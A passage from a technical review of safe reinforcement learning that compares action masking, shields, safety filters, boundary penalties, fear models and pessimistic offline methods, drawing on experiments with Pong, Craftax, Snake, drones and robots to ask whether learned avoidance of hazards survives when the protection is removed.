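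| | Action 0 (sampled) | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with action 2 masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with action 2 masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The gradient for the sampled action is 1 minus its probability, and for each other action it is minus that action's probability. The masked action's gradient is exactly zero because the mask replaces its logit with a constant, so changing the logit doesn't affect the softmax. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the policy with the mask on, but their proof doesn't cover how the network behaves with the mask off.

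An update with a step size of 1 moves the four logits to 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If someone now removes the mask, the learner has a 23 percent chance of taking action 2, which its designers wanted to prevent, but only a 16 percent chance of taking each of the harmless actions 1 and 3.

The same thing happens on the line of eleven positions. Suppose the learner keeps a separate table of logits for each position, all starting at zero. At position 7 it can step back or stay, and a mask blocks the step into 8. The two permitted logits receive equal and opposite updates, so one ends at $x$ and the other at $-x$, while the logit for entering 8 stays at zero. By the time the learner picks the better permitted action 99 percent of the time, $x$ is about 2.3. If the mask is then removed, the learner enters 8 on 9 percent of its visits to 7. If training instead continues until it picks the better action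 99.99 percent of the time, that rate falls only to 1 percent.

These percentages depend on how far training has gone, not on the rewards, so they are the same in cases A and B, and lowering every reward by 10 does not change them. A learner that always took its most probable action would stay out of 8 under both incentives because training had raised another logit above zero. It would enter 8 if the logit for that action had started at 5.

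In a neural network, a blocked action's logit can still change, because the network uses the same weights in every state. The last layer of a typical policy network computes $z_a(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ contains the features that earlier layers extract from the state and $w_a$ contains the weights for action $a$. The mask stops updates to $w_a$ only in states where it blocks $a$. Training raises the logit of $a$ in states where $a is permitted and useful, which also raises it in states where $a$ is blocked if their features are similar.

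*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. The action "descend" works only on a staircase, so the mask blocks it almost everywhere. In states where it was blocked, the masked agent's network still gave it a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. An even split over the 43 actions, which is roughly where training starts, would give 0.023. Masked training had therefore made the blocked action at least ten times as likely as it was at the start, and only the mask kept the agent from taking it.

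### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with the mask and then evaluated them without it. The agents played μRTS, a small real-time strategy game, in which they commanded a worker that harvests resources and carries them to a base. Each harvest and each delivery earns a reward of 1, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. The mask restricts which unit the agent can choose to command and which it can choose to attack. Usually, 2 squares hold a unit that the agent can command, out of 16 squares on a 4×4 map and 576 on a 24×24 map. The results are averages over four random seeds.

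| Map | Return with the mask | Return without the mask | Choices of an invalid unit per game, without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

Huang and Ontañón interpret this fairly optimistically. The agents kept some useful behavior, and on the three larger maps they did far better than agents trained with penalties for invalid actions, which earned almost no reward there.

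How to interpret these results depends on what happens after an invalid action. In μRTS, the game discards an order to an empty square and the agent loses a step, so an agent can waste most of its steps and still bring in resources. On the 16×16 map, the agent made at most 200 choices, and at least 165 were invalid. If each invalid choice had been fatal, and they had been spread evenly through the game, the agent would rarely have survived its second step. The returns in the table are therefore weak evidence of how a masked policy would cope with real danger, and the counts of invalid choices are more informative.

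In a variant that Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, the learner samples from the masked probabilities but computes its gradient from the unmasked ones. This small code change alters what the policy learns about blocked actions. In the four-action example, it gives the gradient in the second row of the first table, and the blocked action's logit falls although the learner never tried it. The logit falls only because the reward was positive. With a reward of −1 for every action, the signs would flip and the logit would rise. Algorithms that first subtract an average return from each result largely cancel this push. Naive masking earned about as much reward as ordinary masking or more, but the policy changed far more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map training took much longer to succeed.

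### How an action becomes improbable in states nobody has visited

Without a mask, the learner can propose an action that the environment or a post-shield then blocks. If blocking the action means that nothing happens, the learner wastes a step, and the update lowers the logit of the proposed action. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this can make the action improbable in states the learner has not yet reached, even where it is the right action. They call this effect valid action suppression.

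Let $s^*$ be an unvisited state, and let $a$ be an action that is invalid in every state visited so far. The theorem assumes that the features $\phi$ are fixed and that all $n$ available actions start out equally probable at $s^*$. Two conditions must then hold until the learner reaches $s^*$:

- In every visited state, $a$ is worse than the best valid action by some margin.
- The features of $s^*$ overlap with those of the visited states. More exactly, $\phi(s^*)$ has a positive inner product with the average of the visited features, weighted by how strongly training pushes $a$ down in each state.

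Under these conditions, training step $\tau$ lowers the logit of $a$ at $s^*$ by

$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\, \phi(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a|s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A(s,a)$, the advantage, is how much better or worse $a$ is than the policy's average action in $s$. Let $K$ be the sum of these reductions over all $T$ steps so far. The theorem states that

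$$\pi_T(a|s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}.$$

The proof uses the fact that softmax updates to the $n$ logits in each state sum to zero, so the other actions' logits together gain whatever the logit of $a$ loses. Measured relative to the common starting logit, the numerator of the softmax is $e^{-K}$, and the denominator is at least $n$ because the exponential function is convex. The probability of $a$ is therefore at most $e^{-K}/n$. With 43 actions and $K = 5$, an action that started at 2.3 percent falls to at most 0.016 percent.

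Zabounidis and colleagues also say the suppression is exponential in the number of training steps, but this doesn't follow in general. Each $\kappa_\tau$ contains the factor $\pi(a|s)$, which shrinks as the action loses probability in the visited states, so later steps add less to $K$. With a single visited state and a constant advantage, the probability falls roughly as $1/T$.

Many algorithms give the learner a bonus for keeping its policy random. With a bonus of weight $\beta$ and a largest reward of $r_{\max}$, the probability cannot settle below $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$. This guarantee helps little in practice, because the minimum can be extremely small. With a largest reward of 1 and the values $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which the experiments used for two of the three network types, it is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

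Agents trained without action masking became much less likely to choose certain actions, even where those actions were valid. In Craftax, which ignores invalid commands and gives no reward for them, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In a corridor task with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door while standing next to a closed one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept both probabilities between about 0.5 and 1.

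Zabounidis and colleagues are concerned with useful actions that the learner abandons too early, but the same bound holds whatever the action does at $s^*$, even if it is lethal there. Suppose a robot can send a command to open a valve, and the valves in all its training rooms are disconnected. Sending the command wastes time, so the robot becomes less likely to send it. If the robot later enters a room where the valve is live and releases poisonous gas, it will probably leave the valve shut. An observer might take this for caution, but the robot would be just as likely to leave the valve shut if opening it would put out a fire.

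Avoidance of this kind also disappears once the action becomes useful somewhere. In one Craftax run, the probability of descending on a staircase fell below 0.001, then jumped above 0.1 between about 125 and 150 million frames, when the agent had gathered enough experience on staircases. This avoidance counts as accidental under the tests for robust avoidance, because further training on permitted experience can undo it.

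### Training the network to predict the mask

Masking prevents suppression by stopping the updates that would make the action less likely. It also removes any training signal that would help the network distinguish states where an action is allowed from states where it is not. Zabounidis and colleagues measured how similarly the network represents the two kinds of state by correlating its features between them. Under masked training, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or above.

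One proposal is to supply the missing signal with feasibility classification. The network gets an extra output for each action, which predicts whether the action is valid in the current state. It learns this from the same hand-written rules that produce the mask. This training also updates the shared features, and the correlation fell to about 0.4. Classification errors count for more if they would change what the policy does. The resulting predictor was 99 percent accurate and can replace the true mask at deployment.

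In Craftax, the largest network scored 48.8 with true masks and 43.2 with predicted ones, a drop of about 11 percent. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2 percent because they compare 43.2 with the 43.9 achieved by an agent trained without any mask. A version that did not weight prediction errors by their effect on the policy fell from 45.0 to 21.2 when it switched to predicted masks. An agent trained with masks alone fell to −0.9, but that score overstates its dependence on the mask, because its mask-predicting output had never been trained. The high probability it gave to descending in the wrong places is better evidence of that dependence.

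Craftax's validity rules forbid walking into lava, so they also cover danger. In a simpler version of the game, where touching lava ends the episode, agents scored nearly as much with predicted masks as with true ones (20.4 against 20.5 for one network type). This is only indirect evidence about danger, because the scores do not measure how often the agents died in lava. Adding validity labels also means the blocking is no longer silent, though the labels, like a boundary penalty, provide information only about which actions the rules forbid.

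### Switching a shield off

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried removing a shield from tasks with hazards. Their six grid-world tasks include crossing a maze of traps, avoiding patrolling robots and driving a rover that can run out of fuel. The agent cannot see exactly where it is or what the other robots are doing, so the shield keeps track of every state the agent could be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. To compute the shield, designers need to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities or rewards.

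Carr and colleagues trained the agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. In two conditions, they kept the shield fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The safety violation counts are for 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation possible per episode.

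| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The results in the last column, including the 502 and the 5, reflect relearning as well as generalization from shielded training, because the agents continued to learn after the switch-off. They could now enter the states that the shield had blocked, receive the negative rewards there (−1,000 for a collision in some tasks), and change their behavior accordingly. Carr and colleagues note that after the sudden switch-off, the agent has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions.

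The first column better shows what the agents had learned under the shield. When the shield was switched off suddenly, all 1,867 violations must have occurred in the 4,000 episodes that followed, or in 47 percent of those episodes. Agents that never had a shield committed violations in 63 percent of their training episodes. So a thousand episodes of training under the shield helped somewhat but left the agents far from safe. Carr and colleagues attribute the benefit to the rewards that the shield had helped the agents reach. An agent that already knows a good route to the goal has less reason to try anything else.

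Gradually switching off the shield led to only 27 violations during learning, partly because the shield was still active some of the time. The method's advantage after learning is harder to explain this way, and it fits the idea that an agent learns a lot from a few violations when it already behaves well otherwise. These results do not isolate generalization. Measuring it would require stopping training when the shield is switched off and counting the violations of the unchanged policy.

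A drone experiment comes closer to that test. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight. A safety filter predicted the drone's motion and altered any command that would take it out of bounds. The permitted space was 5 percent smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path perfectly would have meant leaving it. As in case A on the line, the reward encouraged the learner to move towards the barred region.

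Two policies trained with a filter to fly a drone along a path earned returns of 212.6 and 214.1 out of a possible 250 with the filter on. When it was turned off, without further training, they earned 11.2 and 31.2 and could barely follow the path, because they had learned to control the drone and filter as a single system. Both had received mild penalties when the filter corrected them. Policies given penalties ten or a hundred times heavier than the stronger of these kept their returns without the filter, but they also broke the constraints.

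### Keeping the filter on for good

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do not see this dependence as a problem, because they assume the filter stays on at deployment. If it does, it will block any dangerous action the policy chooses, so the designers can let the policy specialize in the task.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem supporting this position in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They start from the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system from ever failing. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if it is certain to keep the system within that set, and otherwise substitutes one that is. The learner trains in an environment that includes the filter. Oh and colleagues prove that the system stays safe throughout training, that algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge in the filtered one, and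 that an optimal policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never risks failure.

The last claim follows from comparing the two sets of policies. A perfect filter never alters a safe action, so any safe policy runs unchanged in the filtered environment, and the best filtered return is at least as high as the best safe return. It can't be higher, because the filter lets through only safe actions. The theorem also requires that training starts from safe states, that the environment's rules do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded.

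The safety guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. An optimal filtered policy may keep proposing fatal actions, like the learner on the line whose blocker kept it at 7 whenever it tried to step into 8. Alshiekh and colleagues accepted this for their shield, and defenders of permanent filters see it as simply a division of labor.

Their argument therefore depends on how close real filters come to perfect ones. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for computing such a filter become impractical beyond about six continuous state dimensions, while their test environment has more than 40. They compared two approximations on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a backup maneuver, and accepted the action only if the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a learned estimate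 of safety, and had fewer violations than unfiltered methods but did not eliminate them. Returns under both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. An overcautious filter is not guaranteed to preserve performance, because it may block a safe action that the best policy needs.

A learned filter misses more safety violations when the learner faces an opponent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games with perfect filters, and tests it with simulated four-legged robots that race each other to a touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained and deployed with the same learned filter won more often than any rival, winning 76.5 percent of games in the symmetric version. Adding the filter only at deployment made rival policies safer but hardly better at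 winning, and in an attack-and-defense version some got worse, because they kept proposing actions that the filter had to override. These results are a good reason to train with the filter on, but robots trained this way still violated safety in 10 percent of the symmetric games and 12 percent of the others.

When a filter can miss, safety also depends on how often the policy attempts the dangerous action. Suppose a filter on the line lets through one in a thousand attempts to enter position 8, whichever policy makes them. The masked learner that attempts this on 9 percent of its visits to position 7 would die about once in 11,000 visits, while a learner that attempts it on 0.1 percent of visits would die once in a million.

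## What penalties at the boundary teach, and how they are forgotten

A boundary penalty is the most direct way to make a learner propose dangerous actions less often. On the line of eleven positions, if the learner tried to move from 7 to 8, the blocker would hold it at 7 and record a reward of −100 for the attempt. The value of that step would then have a negative target, whereas under silent blocking it has none.

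### One row of data at the edge

While the blocker is on, the penalty can be small. Suppose the task continues after each step, staying at 7 earns the reward $r$, a blocked attempt earns the penalty $r^*$, and $V(7)$ is the value of carrying on from 7. Both actions leave the learner at 7, so

$$Q(7,\text{enter}) = r^* + \gamma V(7), \qquad Q(7,\text{stay}) = r + \gamma V(7).$$

The difference is $r^* - r$, so entering looks worse than staying whenever the penalty $r^*$ is below the ordinary reward $r$. A larger penalty gives the network more room for error. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty larger than the maximum total reward for an episode, so that the reward could never outweigh the penalty for a catastrophe, even with the blocker off.

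The penalty need not be constant. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list two alternatives that engineers have used, a penalty proportional to the filter's correction and one specific to the type of filter. *HULK* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, uses a filter that moves unsafe joint targets to the nearest safe ones. One part of its penalty is proportional to $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2} - 1$, where $d$ is the size of the correction and $\sigma$ is 0.5 radians. This part barely penalizes targets just outside the safe range, since a correction of 0.1 radians incurs only 4 percent of the maximum penalty, compared with 63 percent for a correction of 0.5 radians.

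None of these penalties adds data from the interior. In a table, the entries for moves between 8, 9 and 10 stay at zero, so a learner that reached 8 would have no reason to turn back. A network may do better, because the penalty also affects its estimates for nearby positions. In case A, a network that extended the straight line from position 7 (value 7) through position 8 (value −100) would value position 9 at −207. A network that reverted to the average of its nine labels would value it at −8. Both are below the value of every permitted position, so in this case either network would avoid the interior too.

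A dangerous region is harder to learn to avoid when it has a second entrance. Suppose positions 4, 5 and 6 are deadly and every training episode starts at 0. The blocker penalizes the learner for trying to step from 3 to 4, and the learner never gets further. If someone later starts it at 10, it can walk down to 7 and try to step into 6, which it has never been penalized for because it has never tried it. The nearest penalty it received was on the far side of the region, for moving right, but it now needs to avoid moving left.

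### Attempted catastrophes in Pong

Saunders and colleagues measured how well a penalty holds up over a long training run. In Pong, they barred the agent's paddle from a strip at the bottom of the screen that the game's own rewards gave it no reason to avoid. For about four hours, a human watched the agent, blocked its moves into the strip and penalized them. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over. Its training data included only 120 blocked moves, but it blocked every attempt to enter the strip, even by an agent the researchers had previously rewarded for going there.

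The blocker stopped every attempt, so the attempts show what the agent would have done without it. Early in training, the agent made an attempt in about one frame in 166. Once it had learned to avoid the strip, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, but the attempts never stopped. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues varied whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one, and whether it was still learning.

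| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Sampled | no | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | no | 0 (0) |

When the agent always took the most probable action, which should have removed any attempts caused by random sampling, the rate of attempts rose more than sixfold. Only freezing the network lowered it. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Long after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that the network assigned to the catastrophic action kept moving between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3.

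These swings may also explain the high rate for the agent that always took its most probable action. If entering the strip has a probability of 0.3 and every other action is less likely, that agent enters every time, while an agent that samples its actions enters three times in ten. The swings are also a reason for caution about the zero in the last row. Freezing a network fixes its action probabilities, so a network frozen when the probability of entering was high would keep trying to enter.

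Catastrophes also persisted when the agent was allowed to experience them. In another condition, a human blocked the agent at first and then stopped intervening, after which the agent could enter the strip and received the penalty each time it did. Its catastrophe rate fell but seemed to level off above zero.

### Why the penalty wears off

Once a boundary penalty works, the agent rarely triggers it and so gets few new examples of it. The Pong agent updated its network every 20 steps, using only the experience it had just collected. When it tried to enter the strip once per 100,000 frames, roughly one update in 5,000 contained a penalty. The rest changed the shared weights without any example of the penalty.

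Such changes can be large. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured them in DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn" to mean changes in a network's outputs at states outside the training batch, which always include any penalized state the learner has stopped approaching. It also describes how churn in the values and churn in the policy increase each other.

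The line gives a rough idea of how long a penalty might last. Take a network in case A that would value position 8 at 8 if it had never received the penalty. After the penalty, its estimate is −100, which is 108 below that value. If each round of training on the permitted positions closes 0.1 percent of the remaining gap, the estimate passes 7, the value of staying put, after about 4,700 rounds. The learner then tries to enter 8, receives another penalty, and the cycle repeats. A penalty of −1,000 would last about 6,900 rounds, so making the penalty ten times larger makes it last less than 50 percent longer.

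*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) reports this cycle in agents that had no blocker and actually experienced the catastrophe. DQN trains on a buffer of stored experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it make up a smaller share of the buffer. If the buffer is limited in size, those examples eventually drop out, and nothing then stops the policy from drifting back to the behavior that caused the catastrophe.

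Their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, resembles case A. The player stands on a hill between positions 0 and 1, starts somewhere in the middle half, and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn. The reward equals the position, so it rises towards the cliff just past 1. DQN quickly learned a good policy and stayed away from the edge. As training continued, it switched to always moving right and fell off, a problem a tabular learner would not have.

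### Storing the danger where training cannot erase it

Lipton and colleagues add a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether the agent is within a few steps of a catastrophe. The agent keeps every dangerous state in a permanent buffer, and half of each training batch for the fear model comes from it. The agent then subtracts the prediction, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, from the target for its value network:

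$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN did not help, which suggests that it is important to mark the states leading up to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself. How many of those states need marking depends on the task. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fear model that reacted only five moves ahead was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 moves.

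These agents had to experience real catastrophes to fill the fear model's buffer. A blocked learner could fill it with refused proposals instead. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) supply a few example sequences and penalize the agent when its own recent experience resembles them. In a simulated street, the penalty deterred the agent from fatal states it had not sampled.

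An exact record is safer still where one is possible. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) store each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and forbid the agent to repeat it. Entries stay in the table permanently, and other agents can use them. But the table requires discrete states and reliable labels, and it does not cover a similar action in a slightly different state. A network trained on the same pairs can generalize to new ones, but it may let the agent repeat an old mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a network.

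Another approach is to limit changes to the network's weights. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) trained a simulated robot to operate a faucet and then a button, with the same safety limits on both tasks. Violations jumped at the switch under CPO, an algorithm that keeps expected safety costs below a set limit. Safe EWC, which also discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, avoided the jump, but its performance was probably lower as a result. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had already found that CPO forgets more than an algorithm designed to retain old tasks. The agents in both papers experienced violations during training, so those trained with CPO forgot despite first-hand experience of danger.

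### Penalizing every blocked move in Snake

In the Pong experiment, the agent was penalized only for actions it proposed. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tried a scheme that penalizes more actions, using a two-player version of the game Snake. At each crossing, their shield calculates the probability that a corridor leads to a collision within the next few steps and blocks the corridors that are too risky. An "informed" shield also gives the learner −100 for every blocked corridor at each crossing the learner reaches, whether or not it proposed to take that corridor. The penalties therefore continue after the learner stops proposing blocked corridors.

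The researchers trained a deep Q-learning agent for 270,000 steps under four conditions. Its rewards encouraged it to win by cutting off the other snake, which required getting close. The strict informed shield penalized any corridor with more than a 1 percent risk. The permissive one penalized only corridors where a collision was more likely than not. Each trained policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

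| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Silent shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, permissive | 741 | 925 |

With a shield on, all four policies did about equally well. Without one, the agent that had been free to crash during training was clearly the best. Strict penalties closed 45 percent of the gap between silent shielding and no shielding, and permissive penalties closed 25 percent. In 1,000 games, chance alone could explain the difference between the strict and permissive results (776 and 741), but not the difference between either and the unshielded agent's 870. New training runs might shift all three figures, since the comparison appears to use one final policy per condition. Unlike the agents in Carr and colleagues' switch-off experiment, these did not learn during the test, so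 the results reflect only what they had learned during training.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too long before the harm. It punishes a turn that might lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent is punished for the crash itself. The strict penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the risk. The learner loses 100 for choosing a corridor with a 2 percent chance of a crash, the same as for a certain crash, although the expected loss from the crash penalty is only 2.

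The lack of data from the interior may matter just as much. An unshielded agent often gets into tight corners and learns which ones it can escape, but an agent under a strict shield rarely sees one. After one bad turn in the test, the shielded agent is therefore in states where it has little experience and no penalties to go by.

### Clamping the targets around a danger zone

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result on a simpler hazard. The agent moves in steps of 0.05 within a square two units wide, towards a goal that changes each episode. In the middle of the square is a circular danger zone of radius 0.4, with a core of radius 0.2. Starts and goals lie outside the zone, but the direct route between them often runs through it.

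For each action, the agent's network outputs the probability of reaching the goal, not the discounted reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest probability. It learns by treating whatever position it reached as though that had been the goal, and by lowering the probabilities of actions that missed the goal it was given. To teach the agent about the hazard, Zhang and colleagues used what they call clamping, which sets the training target to zero for any action whose intended next position was dangerous. Zero is the lowest output the network can produce, so a clamped action cannot rank above any other.

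They compared five ways of training this agent. Clamping alone let it enter the zone. Two variants silently blocked unsafe moves, by substituting the best safe action ("re-select") or by leaving the agent where it was ("stay"). The last two added clamping to each kind of blocking. All four variants with blocking kept the agent out of the zone, except that random movement noise could push it slightly over the edge because the blocker checked only intended moves.

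Zhang and colleagues turned off both clamping and blocking, then ran 5,000 test trajectories per method and setting, across five random seeds. Almost all the variants reached their goals accurately and kept out of the core. Only one of the five variants could enter the zone during training, so most of the successes came from agents with no experience inside it. The agents also routed around the zone, though the main measure counts only entries into the core. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as practical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

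Clamping cannot take all the credit, because the silently blocked variants had no danger labels. Part of the explanation may be a term in the training objective that pushes the score of every action towards zero. Consider one position and one goal, and let $f$ be the share of successful examples there in which the agent took a particular action. The imitation part of the objective for that action's score $p$ is

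$$-f \ln p - \alpha \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = f/(f+\alpha)$. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. An action that appears in every example gets a score of 0.83, and one that appears in none gets zero. If the records contain only executed moves, a blocked move never appears in them, so its score falls to zero without any label. The objective would treat a harmless move that the blocker refused in the same way.

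### Copying the overseer's corrections

An overseer who takes control also shows the learner what to do instead. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used this to train a drone to fly between obstacles. In simulation, the overseer was a program that took over in situations where human pilots had done so. The drone received a penalty of 5 for each moment under the program's control, compared with a maximum ordinary reward of 7. One version received only this penalty for interventions, while another was also trained to copy the program's actions during them.

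Wang and colleagues then removed the overseer and flew the drones through ten new obstacle layouts. The penalty-only drone collided in 42 percent of flights. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which had crashed during training and been penalized for it, collided in 22.5 percent. The drone that also copied the corrections had no collisions.

The penalty-only method excludes the overseer's steps from the policy update because the drone did not choose those actions. It fails because the drone learns to avoid situations that trigger an intervention, but not how to fly once it is in one. The drone performed acceptably with the overseer present, when this hardly matters. Without the overseer, it drifts close to an obstacle and has never learned to turn away. The overseer's corrections supply data for those positions.

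Wang and colleagues say the drone learned to avoid collisions without having seen one in training. Its training data contained no collisions, but the simulated overseer prevented only about 95 percent of them, and the researchers discarded the episodes in which it failed. The result of zero collisions also comes from only the last five evaluations on ten layouts, too few to rule out a collision rate of a few percent. The researchers also trained a physical drone, which needed less intervention over time, but they judged it too dangerous to test without a human ready to take over.

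*CBF-RL* (2025) combines a filter with a safety term in the reward during training, then removes the filter. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world. *HULK* uses the same method and states that the filter's theoretical guarantee does not carry over to the policy once the filter is removed.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to assign causes.

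| Experiment | Hazard | What the learner is told | Incentive to approach | Without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | fixed strip | penalty for proposed moves | none | would enter in about 1 episode in 80, while still learning |
| Snake | moves with both snakes | penalty for every blocked move at visited crossings | strong | 741 or 776 wins, against 870 |
| Danger zone | fixed circle | zero target for unsafe moves, in three of five variants | direct route often crosses it | almost all variants avoid the core |
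| Drone, penalty only | new obstacle layouts | penalty for interventions | reward for progress | 42 percent collide |
| Drone, with corrections | new obstacle layouts | the same penalty and the right action | reward for progress | none collide |

Unlike the other policies, the Pong agent kept learning while it was tested. It still tried repeatedly to enter the hazard, even though the hazard was simple, the penalty was huge and it had no incentive to enter. When Saunders and colleagues froze the agent, its attempts almost disappeared, a result similar to that of the danger zone.

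Forgetting is a less likely explanation for Snake, because the informed shield kept sending penalties throughout training. The edge of the hazard in Snake depends on the positions of both snakes' bodies, and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the snakes' length. The learner received penalties only at the crossings it reached, so it had to generalize to most of the edge. The circle around the danger zone, by contrast, is only about 50 steps long, and agents approached it from every side, so training could cover nearly all of it.

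The incentive probably matters too. Könighofer and colleagues also trained a cautious Snake agent that earned most of its reward from eating apples and nothing for cutting off its opponent. For that agent, strict penalties significantly reduced unshielded crashes compared with silent shielding, but permissive penalties did not. The unshielded learner still crashed less, and its lead was larger for the aggressive agent. But the two agents played on different maps, which may also have affected the results. The danger zone also shows that the training can work despite an incentive to cross, at least when a safe detour reaches the same goal.

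The drone comparison is the best controlled, since both versions had the same overseer, obstacles and penalty. Adding the corrections cut the collision rate from 42 percent to zero, so the content of the feedback at the boundary can matter more than whether the learner gets any. Researchers could easily run a similar test on the danger zone by labeling three quarters of the circle, keeping the agent away from the rest during training, and then counting how often it enters through the unlabeled quarter.

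## Pessimistic values: avoiding whatever is unfamiliar

Penalties and corrections at the boundary require an overseer, but an offline learner may have only a fixed set of records in which nobody approached the danger. A pessimistic learner lowers its value estimates wherever data are thin or absent, so it prefers actions whose results it has seen. Engineers developed these methods to prevent runaway overestimates of the value of unseen actions. The methods keep the learner out of a barred region as a by-product, because that region is one of many places without data.

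### Restricting the learner to recorded actions

The simplest way to keep unseen actions out of the estimates is to take the maximum in the Q-learning target over recorded actions only. Fujimoto and colleagues call this batch-constrained Q-learning, and its target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the batch of recorded transitions. The learner obeys the same restriction when it acts. On the line of eleven positions, the records at position 7 contain staying and stepping back, but never entering 8. A tabular learner of this kind therefore never considers entering, whatever value the table holds for 8 and however someone shifts, multiplies or reverses the rewards. Its avoidance passes all four tests for robustness.

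Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. The proof requires the data to include an action taken from every recorded next state, unless the episode ends there. The guarantee weakens if transitions are random.

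With continuous actions, the learner has no exact list of recorded actions to choose from, so the deep version of the method, BCQ, trains a generative model to produce actions like those recorded in a given state. The learner draws $n$ candidates from the model, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$ it imitates the data, and with large values of both it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

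This makes the edge of the permitted region approximate. If careful drivers never used more than half throttle, a $\Phi$ of 0.1 lets the learner go up to 0.6. The generative model also shares weights across states. Stepping right is an ordinary recorded action at positions 0 to 6, so the model may well produce it at position 7 too, much as the masked Craftax agents gave "descend" a high probability away from staircases.

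In the three Hopper experiments where offline DDPG had failed, BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates were stable. When it learned from an expert whose actions were random 30 percent of the time and noisy otherwise, it did much better than that expert.

The ranking term that Gulcehre and colleagues add to training leaves every action available. For a recorded action $a_t$, it is

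$$\sum_{i \ne t} \max\big(Q(s,a_i) - Q(s,a_t) + \nu,\, 0\big)^2,$$

which is zero once every other action scores at least $\nu$ below the recorded one. They warn that this loss favors frequent actions over good ones when the data come from a poor policy. They therefore give more weight to transitions from episodes that turned out well.

### The conservative Q-learning loss

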